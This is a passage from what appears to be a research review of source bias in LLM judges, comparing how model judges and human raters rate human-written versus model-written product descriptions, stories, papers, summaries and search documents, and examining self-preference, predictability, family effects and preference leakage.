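The most direct way to look for source bias is to have people and judge models evaluate the same human-written and model-written texts, then check whether the judges favor the models' texts more than people do. G-Eval reported an early sign of this bias in 2023, when GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above summaries by people, even where human raters had preferred the human-written ones. Later studies made similar comparisons with advertisements, abstracts, stories, research papers and search results. The judges differ from people by more than 50 percentage points in some of these studies and show no sign of preferring model-written text in others.

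### Recommending products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five language models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions.

The models didn't see the human-written text that theirs would be compared with. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a plain list of features, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For each paper, they received the full text without its abstract. They were also given a word limit, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For films, they received only the title and year and wrote from memory, so their summaries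 could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

Each of the five models then chose between the human-written and model-written versions, seeing every pair in both orders. The models had to recommend a product from a marketplace, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, rather than say which text was better. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made similar choices without knowing which texts a model had written. The model-written texts they saw were all by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

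| Text | Model that wrote it | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text | Gap | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points | 2.7 |
| Product description | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points | 1.6 |
| Paper abstract | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points | 0.8 |
| Paper abstract | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points | 0.4 |
| Film summary | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points | 0.5 |
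| Film summary | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point | 0.0 |

The last column expresses each gap as b, the bias term in the Bradley–Terry model, treating all the pairs in a row as one contest. The gap is by far the largest for GPT-4's product descriptions, where people and models have opposite preferences. The 89% is an average over the five models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculates the results from the published counts and gives a range of 77% to 95%, with no clear sign that models preferred their own text to other models'. For abstracts and films, people and models both liked GPT-4's versions, the models somewhat more.

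Laurito and colleagues argue that a strong preference is a defect in itself, because the product is the same whichever description the buyer reads. This argument is weaker for abstracts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) accept in *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, that an abstract's style may be a fair sample of the paper's style. The argument is weaker still for a judge that scores answers, because the text is what the judge is supposed to assess. The case that such a judge is defective therefore rests on comparing its preferences with people's.

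The human percentages are probably a few points too low. The human assistants could answer "no preference", whereas the researchers discarded any reply in which a model failed to choose. In the earlier version, the assistants chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 94 times and the sellers' 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. These counts give the table's 29% for GPT-3.5 only if the 42 answers stay in the total. Counting each as half a win gives 36%. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the same change raises the human figure in the earlier data from 46% to 53%. A correction of that size would remove more than half of the 11-point gap on abstracts but would barely change the gap on GPT-4's product descriptions.

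Position bias, on the other hand, makes the models' preference look weaker than it is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and chooses by content in the remaining 20%, where it favors model-written text nine times out of ten. Over both orders, it picks the model-written text

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

of the time. Averaging over both orders doesn't recover the 90%. Llama 3.1 picked the first product 73% of the time, so its preference on content may have been stronger than its results suggest.

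Yu responded to the study in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) separate Yu's conceptual questions about identity from what they see as a possible misunderstanding about the datasets. They say that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, because sellers often hire professionals and academics put a lot of effort into abstracts. They add that many other sites reuse Wikipedia's text.

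These are general statements about such texts, and they don't establish that the 109 product descriptions were well written. Bad writing by the sellers could explain a high win rate for GPT-4's descriptions, but it would not explain why models chose them 53 points more often than people did. If the sellers wrote badly, GPT-4's descriptions should also have looked better to people.

Hiring may have a similar problem. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which LLMs preferred résumés they had generated over human-written ones, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. According to the abstract, this bias ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. Each model judged its own résumés, so the figure combines any general preference for model-written text with a preference for the model's own.

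### Scoring stories and research papers

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a very high win rate. Scores better show how large the preference is, provided the judge uses enough of its scale.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction, and had five LLMs write another 100. People and a judge model rated the stories on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. People scored the models' stories significantly higher on two qualities, authenticity and elaboration. The judge scored them significantly higher on all 11, and Tutone and colleagues conclude that LLMs are strongly biased in favor of AI-generated stories.

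Counting significant results is a poor way to measure bias, because it doesn't show how much larger the judge's gap between the two sources is than people's. On fluency, for example, the judge gave the models' stories an average of 5.00 and the human-written ones 4.43, a gap of 0.57. People gave them 3.63 and 3.44, a gap of 0.19. The judge's extra lean toward the models was therefore 0.38. The same calculation from the published averages gives these results for all 11 qualities:

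| Quality | Judge's gap | People's gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Flexibility | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Usefulness | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Authenticity | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Originality | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Value | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
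| Elaboration | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

The difference averages 0.26 points on a five-point scale. It is more than twice its standard error only for novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity, if the published standard errors are combined as though the four averages were independent.

On creativity, the subject of the study, the judge favored the models' stories no more than people did. The judge's gap of 0.10 was statistically significant and people's gap of 0.11 was not, because the judge's scores varied much less. But this result can't rule out bias, because the judge gave every model-written story a 5 for creativity, the highest score possible. The human-written stories averaged 4.90, so the models' lead could not have been larger than 0.10. On elaboration, the human-written stories averaged 4.86, and the models' lead was again the largest possible, 0.14. With the human-written stories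 scored that high, the judge could not have shown the gap of 0.37 that people did.

The result for creativity changes when each gap is measured in standard deviations of the scores. If the standard errors reflect 100 stories from each source, the judge's gap is about 0.35 and people's is 0.12. But the ceiling also reduced the spread of the judge's scores, so this comparison isn't reliable either.

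The study is reasonable evidence that this judge had a moderate bias on some qualities. It doesn't establish a strong bias, because the judge gave nearly everything full marks. The judge was also poor at ranking the human-written stories against each other. The Kendall correlation between its scores and people's scores was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

Scores for research papers leave more room at the top of the scale. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 real submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 played all the reviewers, scoring each paper from 1 to 10, responding to a simulated rebuttal and writing a final summary. The models' papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the conference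 accepted 78% of the models' papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

When the researchers paired model-written and human-written papers with the same keywords, the model's paper won 66% of the time, the human's won 26%, and 8% were ties. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 acted as reviewers. A preference for longer papers can't explain this, since the models' papers were shorter.

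Li, Gu and colleagues compared the judge with people on the 15 pairs with the largest differences in score. The model-written papers in these pairs averaged 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.68. Human annotators preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3%.

The annotators' 33% can't be compared directly with the judge's 66%, because the judge's figure covers all the pairs and the annotators saw only 15 selected ones. On those 15, the judge presumably preferred the model's paper nearly every time. The annotators' percentages are consistent with 30 verdicts, with 17 for the human-written paper, 10 for the model's and 3 undecided. A 17 to 10 split could easily arise by chance even if the papers were equally good. The check is weak evidence that people preferred the human-written papers, but good evidence that they didn't share the judge's preference where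 it was strongest. It doesn't provide an estimate of the bias across the other pairs.

The papers also differed in content, because the system that wrote the models' papers predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. If the judge accepted tidy, invented results more readily than the annotators did, it would have favored the models' papers for a reason mostly unrelated to writing style.

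The researchers also had an LLM rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, which was meant to leave the content unchanged. After the LLM had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase of 0.25 is almost as large as the original gap of 0.28 between human-written and model-written papers, though the rephrased papers had started with below-average scores. The increase is source bias only to the extent that human reviewers would not have found the rephrased versions better.

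The judge also treated critical topics differently depending on the source. Human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative keywords, while model-written papers scored higher. This may be because the models' abstracts kept a positive tone however many of these words they contained. Adding a constant b for source would not correct the difference, because the effect of critical topics is opposite for the two sources.

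### Texts that share most of their wording

When a model's text is close to the human original, judges have less reason to prefer either. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind to the Human Touch*, using human-written summaries of about 100 words from two collections, CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, and model-written summaries of similar length. Nine small judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, made more than 94,000 choices between human and model summaries. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge made it with the summaries shown in both orders, and called the rest ties.

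The researchers also measured how many words and short phrases each pair of summaries shared, averaging four standard overlap scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Few of the ordinary model summaries scored above about 0.5. To get closer matches, they asked models to rephrase the human-written summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

None of the judges chose the human-written summary often. All but the smallest chose the model's summary more often when the two summaries shared less wording, even when the model had only a billion parameters. As the overlap increased, the judges were more likely to choose by position, picking whichever summary came first or whichever came last. Once the overlap passed 0.5, Mistral 7B chose the model's summary less than 25% of the time. Some decline in preference for the model's summary is inevitable, since judges have little reason to prefer one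 of two nearly identical texts.

Fang and colleagues had no human ratings of these pairs, so they could not separate the judges' bias from a real difference in quality. People may also prefer the models' summaries. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) gave crowd workers unlabeled summaries of articles from news sites such as CNN and the Daily Mail, and the workers chose the model's summary 55% of the time. If readers had similar preferences for Fang's pairs, they would still have chosen the human-written summary much more often than the judges did. But the two studies used different models and summary lengths, so the 55% is only a rough guide.

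Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found no preference for rewritten text in a search experiment reported in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They took 4,000 pairs of a search query and a document from a collection that predates the widespread use of modern AI writing tools. Human assessors had rated each document's relevance to its query on a four-level scale, and the sample contained 1,000 pairs at each level. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the relevance of the originals and the rewrites. Slightly more of the rewrites received low ratings, whereas a preference for model-written text should have raised the ratings.

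Balog and colleagues then ranked the documents in the best possible order according to the human labels and had Gemini 1.5 Pro evaluate that ranking with each version of the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.883 with the originals and 0.868 with the rewrites on queries from 2019. On queries from 2020, it scored 0.818 with the originals and 0.825 with the rewrites. Neither difference was statistically significant.

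This null result deserves as much weight as the positive findings. The sample was large, and the rewriter and judge came from the same model family, which should have made a preference easier to find. The main limitation is that the study covers only one rewriter and one judge. The researchers also assumed that rewriting didn't change a document's relevance, citing human checks in an earlier study that used the same method. If some rewrites lost useful details, a small preference for model-written text could have offset that loss and gone undetected.

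Gemini 1.5 Pro had another bias, toward a ranking made by an LLM. Balog and colleagues also compared rankings by LLMs with ideal rankings built from the human labels. On the 2019 queries, when scored with human assessors' labels, the ideal ranking got 0.892 and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, they got 0.864 and 0.947. Both rankings contained only the original human-written documents, so the judge was favoring an LLM's choice of documents, not its prose.

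The null result may not apply to *retrievers*, which are models that find documents likely to match a query. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that some retrievers initially had little or no preference but favored LLM-written passages after training on relevance labels. The preference remained on most datasets when the LLM-written passages were longer than the human-written ones, so a preference for short passages can't explain it. However, retrievers learn to score passages from examples, whereas Gemini was following a prompt.

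### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in how the model's text was produced and in what the judge had to decide.

| Study | Model's text | Judge's task | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | New text from the same facts, or from memory | Recommend an item | Chose the model's text more often by −1 to 53 points |
| Tutone and colleagues | New stories | Score 11 qualities | Favored the models' stories more by −0.23 to 0.55 points out of 5 |
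| Li, Gu and colleagues | New papers from the same keywords | Review a paper | Had a strong preference that people didn't share on 15 selected pairs |
| Fang and colleagues | New summaries and close rephrasings | Pick the better summary | No human ratings |
| Balog and colleagues | Rewrites of human-written documents | Rate relevance to a query | No rise in ratings, assuming relevance stayed the same |

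One possible explanation is that a rewrite differs too little from the original to change the judge's score much. The results on summaries fit this explanation, but the polished research papers were also rewrites, and their scores went up.

The judge's task probably matters more. A document's relevance to a query depends mostly on its subject and facts, which a careful rewrite preserves. Style matters more when a judge reviews a paper or chooses between advertisements. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which LLMs favored their own text when the prompt focused on style, but not when they had to use passages for facts. That study concerned self-preference, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

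The coarse scale in the search experiment is a less likely explanation. A small preference would leave most ratings on a four-level scale unchanged, but it should have moved some of the 4,000 documents up a level.

A judge can also appear neutral because it can't tell good text from bad. In the earlier version of the product and abstract experiments, Qwen1.5 4B, the smallest model in the results, chose model-written text between 50% and 56% of the time, much less often than most of the larger models. Near-random choices could easily explain this. That explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro less well, because its kappa with the human assessors was between 0.36 and 0.46 when the researchers reduced the labels to relevant and not relevant.

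The type of text and the model that wrote it also affect the result. Laurito and colleagues used the same five judges in all three experiments, but the gap between judges and people ranged from −1 to 53 points. The gap was larger for GPT-4's text than for GPT-3.5's in every experiment. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a good reason not to apply a figure from one benchmark to another that uses newer models.

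None of these studies varied only the judge's task. In a better test, one judge and one group of people would rate the same pairs of texts on relevance and on overall quality.

### People as the yardstick

The measured bias depends on the human raters as much as on the judge. In the product experiment, six human assistants represented shoppers in general. If the share of model-written descriptions that individual shoppers choose has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of six shoppers has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. An error of that size could not explain a gap of 53 points, but it might explain the 12-point gap on GPT-4's film summaries. Asking the same six assistants for more choices would not reduce the error much, because it comes mainly from differences between people.

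Raters also need the right knowledge for the task. Ordinary shoppers are suitable judges of product descriptions, but a research assistant may not choose papers for a literature review as a specialist would. People and models need to answer the same question. According to the 2024 version of the product experiment, the research assistants chose the description they preferred, while the models recommended a product. A person might find one description more pleasant to read and still recommend the other product.

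Human raters also have source preferences. Zhu and colleagues collected 16,200 ratings from crowd workers, who compared human-written text with text by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. The workers saw the texts with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. No worker could take part in more than one condition for the same kind of text.

| Share choosing the human-written text | No label | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
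|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased encyclopedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Workers slightly preferred the models' text in all three tasks when the texts were unlabeled, but strongly preferred whichever text was labeled human. They chose human-written introductions in about 65% of comparisons when the labels were correct and 32% when the introductions were labeled as AI-generated. If a study told its raters who wrote each text but didn't tell the judge, the judge would therefore look heavily biased toward models even if it had no bias.

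LLM judges can react to labels in the same direction. In Popov's second study, the judges gave texts lower scores under a model's name than under a person's. A judge that penalizes a model's name can still prefer model-written prose when the text is unlabeled.

Raters can still guess which text a person wrote when the labels are removed. Zhu and colleagues asked the workers in the unlabeled condition to identify the human-written text before choosing the one they preferred. The workers were wrong about half the time on introductions and persuasive writing, and 43% of the time on summaries. Expertise in language may not help much. The researchers cite a study in which linguists correctly identified AI-written academic text only 38.9% of the time. But people who use a particular chatbot every day may recognize its style.

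If a rater's guess affects preferences as strongly as a label does, even imperfect recognition can change the result. Suppose raters identify the human-written introduction 70% of the time. They would then choose it in

0.7 × 64.8% + 0.3 × 31.6% = 54.8%

of comparisons, up from 48.2% if they guessed at random. The models' win rate among people would fall by almost 7 points, and the judge's source bias would appear 7 points larger than it should. An error of 7 points is small next to the gap on GPT-4's product descriptions, but more than half the size of the gap on its film summaries.

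Researchers can check whether recognizing the source affected raters' preferences by asking them to guess the source of each text after they have rated it. Asking beforehand, as Zhu and colleagues did, draws attention to authorship and may influence the choice. If the raters guess no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to have distorted their preferences. If they guess well, the researchers should report how strongly preferences follow the guesses. Comparing only the raters who guessed right with those who guessed wrong would not show whether recognition changed their preferences, because people may also assume that the text they like better is human-written.

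## Why judges favour model-written text

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why LLM judges favour model-written text. A judge may recognise its own writing and favour it. It may favour text that it can predict easily, whoever wrote it, or text from models related to it. The model-written text may also be better than the human-written text, in which case a benchmark should keep the preference.

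| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own text | Compare its verdicts on its own text and on other models' text that is equally good and equally predictable | Its own text still wins more often |
| The judge favors predictable text | Measure how probable the judge finds each answer | Equally probable answers do equally well, whoever wrote them |
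| The judge favors its relatives | Show the same answers to related and unrelated judges | The related judge gives them more wins |
| The model's text is better | Use questions with checkable answers, or have people rate the same pairs | The judge prefers the model only as often as the facts or the raters do |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A judge model can usually predict its own text and related models' text better than other text, so a preference for its own text, for related models' text or for predictable text can look like either of the others.

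### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggest that LLM judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B write their own summaries. They then showed each model its summary beside one by a person or another model, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

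Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and those models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. But fine-tuning for recognition made the models generally more confident in their choices, which could have raised both scores.

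The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but comparisons between two models can reveal self-preference without them. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, at least one of them is favouring itself. All three models preferred their own text most strongly when comparing it with human-written summaries, but this check isn't possible there, so some of that preference could reflect quality.

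Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries from human-written ones, but not from those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A judge with only this ability could favour model-written text in general without recognizing which text is its own.

Later studies suggest that self-recognition plays a smaller role. Żatuchin cites two, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. If recognition were driving this effect, revealing who wrote each answer should have strengthened it, but the effect fell by about 8%.

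### Predictability

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. A language model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Its *perplexity* on the text is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

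Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the site's users chose each reply. Four of the six open models they tested favored the reply with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, those four judges chose their own replies about as often as other models' replies. Self-preference could therefore be a by-product of favoring predictable text, although length or layout might also vary with perplexity and explain part of the pattern.

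The study's self-preference score for GPT-4, 0.52, is easy to misread. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, and the score is the difference between these rates. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and when preferences are this one-sided, a judge can score high even if its win rates are correct. For example, a judge that picked GPT-4's reply in a random 87.6% of pairs would score 0.75 while giving GPT-4 the same win rate as people did. The published counts show that GPT-4 chose its own reply in 89.9% of pairs, only 2.3 percentage points more often than people did. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a bias of about 0.2.

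Style may help make text predictable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined response style as a source of self-preference on open-ended tasks. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in one style cut the effect by a third to a half.

Wataoka and colleagues' pairs contained no human-written replies, so the study can't show whether favouring predictable text puts human writers at a disadvantage, though it might well. Developers train their models on overlapping text and often on each other's outputs, so a phrase that is probable under one judge model may be probable under all of them. A lawyer's blunt or unusual letter could then lose points with every judge on a panel.

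### Separating a judge's own model from a shared taste

In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, the same five models wrote the texts and judged them. Żatuchin used this overlap to test whether judges favored their own model's text in particular. For each of the three kinds of text, the results form a table with five writers and five judges, and each cell gives the share of choices that went to the model-written text over the human-written one. Żatuchin divides each cell into parts:

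share = overall average + generator effect + judge effect + own-model term + noise.

The generator effect is how much more often all the judges choose one model's text than another's. The judge effect is how readily a judge chooses model-written text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model term applies only to the five cells in which a model judges its own text.

Each model appears once as a writer and once as a judge in the five cells where models judge their own text, so the writer and judge effects cancel out. The own-model term is the average of those five cells minus the average of the other twenty. For product descriptions, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 points.

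To test whether chance could explain this difference, Żatuchin shuffled the labels showing which judge was the same model as each writer. Five judges can be matched with five writers in 120 ways. If a judge's identity has no effect, the true matching should give a difference typical of the 120. On products, 29 of the 120 matchings gave a difference at least as large as the true one, so p = 0.24.

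| Text | Own-model term | p |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three pooled | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The pooled estimate is 1.9 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 4. The test would have detected a pooled effect of 5 points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points. The judge that chose a writer's text most often was the writer's own model in only 4 of the 15 rows, and chance alone would produce about 3.

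Some results changed between runs by far more than they would if all 21,828 choices were independent. For example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run and 70% in another. A simpler analysis that treats the choices as independent would wrongly find the pooled effect highly significant.

Position bias can also distort individual results. Llama 3.1 decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of the others. This made it appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points. On the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points.

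All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than people did, by 41 to 59 points. This shared preference is at least ten times as large as the pooled own-model term. The contrast is weaker for films, where the gap for GPT-4's summaries was only 12 points and the own-model term was 5.4, with a confidence interval reaching 12, so a sizeable own-model preference remains possible there.

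Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the finding bears on its business. If all models favour the same text, a company can write one description for all of them. The counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A more serious limitation is that the five models date from 2024 or earlier and were recommending items, not scoring answers.

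Żatuchin applied the same test to a study by Tan and colleagues and found an own-model term of 14.8 points. In that study, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. A passage written by a model tends to repeat what that model would have answered without it, so it is impossible to tell whether the model favoured its own writing or agreed with the content. The same problem arises when a judge scores a chatbot's wrong answer and would have given that answer itself.

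### Warranted preference and shared mistakes

Questions with checkable answers let researchers separate bias from merit. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave 11 judge models questions on maths, general knowledge and programming. Each judge compared its own answer with answers from seven other models. The researchers then looked at the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

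When strong models chose their own answers, the choice was usually correct. In maths, it was correct about 97% of the time for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 95% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the other two subjects, the figures were between 81% and 89%. But when Qwen's maths answer was wrong and the other answer was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both results can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 such questions. As a judge, it votes for itself on 88 of those 90 and on 8 of the other 10. Of its 96 votes for itself, 88 (92%) are correct, even though it chose its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong. A judge that always voted for itself would be correct 90% of the time, so a high share of correct votes is weak evidence that the judge can recognize a better answer.

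A judge that chooses its own wrong answer doesn't necessarily favour itself, because it may be unable to solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 48%, only the difference of 2 percentage points is self-preference.

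This comparison removed most of the measured self-preference. Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong maths answers 28% of the time, 2 percentage points less often than for other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant. The introduction and conclusion both attribute the other 89.6% to the baseline, but the abstract describes that figure differently.

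Some larger models still favoured their own answers. On general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 19 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 23 points more often. These estimates come from only 50 and 58 questions, respectively.

The 10.4% doesn't measure source bias. The substitute answers also came from language models, so a general preference for model-written text would raise the baseline, and subtracting the baseline would remove that preference's effect. To measure source bias with checkable questions, a researcher could select questions that either a professional or a model answered correctly, but not both. An unbiased judge should pick the professional's wrong answers about as often as the model's, provided the mistakes are equally hard to spot.

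### Judges that lean against themselves

Some judges mark down their own answers to open-ended questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 counted as equally good. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. As a baseline, it also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target.

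| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target answer in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine leaned against them, and three had no clear preference. The average of all 20 differences is under 2 points. A difference near zero doesn't always mean that a model judges fairly. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time and the target answer just as rarely, which suggests that it mostly chose by position.

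The main weakness is that two LLMs decided which answers were equal. If they overrate Claude's style, the Claude answers they rate as equal are slightly worse than the answers they are paired with, and a fair judge would reject them. Yang, Hu and colleagues checked the classification against three experts on difficult cases and found 80% agreement. That is reasonable for borderline answers, but the classification could still contain errors that affect some models more than others.

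The medical study found that every judge favoured its own answers. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), however, ten judges scored their own answers from 38% below (GPT-4o) to 90% above (GLM-4-Flash) the average score the other judges gave those answers. Subtracting the same amount from every judge's self-score to correct for self-preference would therefore make some judges less accurate.

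### Related models

A judge may favour models from its own family even when no judge scores its own text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is the difference between the win rate it gives that family and the win rate other families' judges give it. Comparing the judge's win rates for its own and other families is misleading because some families write better answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a 62% win rate, and judges from the other families gave them 54.4% because the answers were good. The Qwen judge's extra support was therefore only 7.6 points, although it gave the other families' answers an average of 46%, 16 points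 less than Qwen's. The Yi judge treated Yi's answers about as well as the others', giving them 49.7%, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%, so the Yi judge also added 7.6 points.

With this correction, the family effect averaged 6.7 points and ranged from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human labels for the pairs where two annotators agreed didn't reduce the effect. Żatuchin also cites a clinical study by Philipp and colleagues, which found effects of 6.6 points for GPT models and 11.5 for Gemma models.

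Predictability accounts for part of this preference. On average, the judges gave tokens in their own family's text a probability of about 50% and tokens in other families' text about 25% (perplexities of 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues included predictability in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but did not disappear. They don't claim that predictability caused the preference. The judges were also unreliable, reversing 55% of their decisions when the order of the answers changed, so the sizes of these effects may differ for stronger models.

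When an LLM judge favours models from its own family, human professionals can't benefit. If a Qwen judge compares a lawyer's answer with another Qwen model's, only the model's answer can gain extra points this way. Benchmark builders therefore need to check for this family effect when the judge and candidate share a developer, as when the *GDPval* grader scores OpenAI's outputs.

### Preference leakage

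Models can be related through their training data even when different companies make them. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge favors a model because that model was trained on text from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

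The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges but gets 60% from its own teacher. That is 10 points above the average, or 20% of it, so the leakage score is 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
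|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage was also large between Llama and Gemini, but close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score compares two judges, so any preference they share cancels out. The near-zero score may therefore mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences rather than none.

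Leakage rose with the share of training text from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage also depended on the training method. Mistral's score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model supplied only preferences between answers instead of the answers.

When the judges had to pick out their own students' text from a pair, they were right only 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, which further weakens the recognition explanation. But a small classifier trained to tell three students' text apart was right 82% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces in it. Those traces could influence a judge even if it couldn't identify their source.

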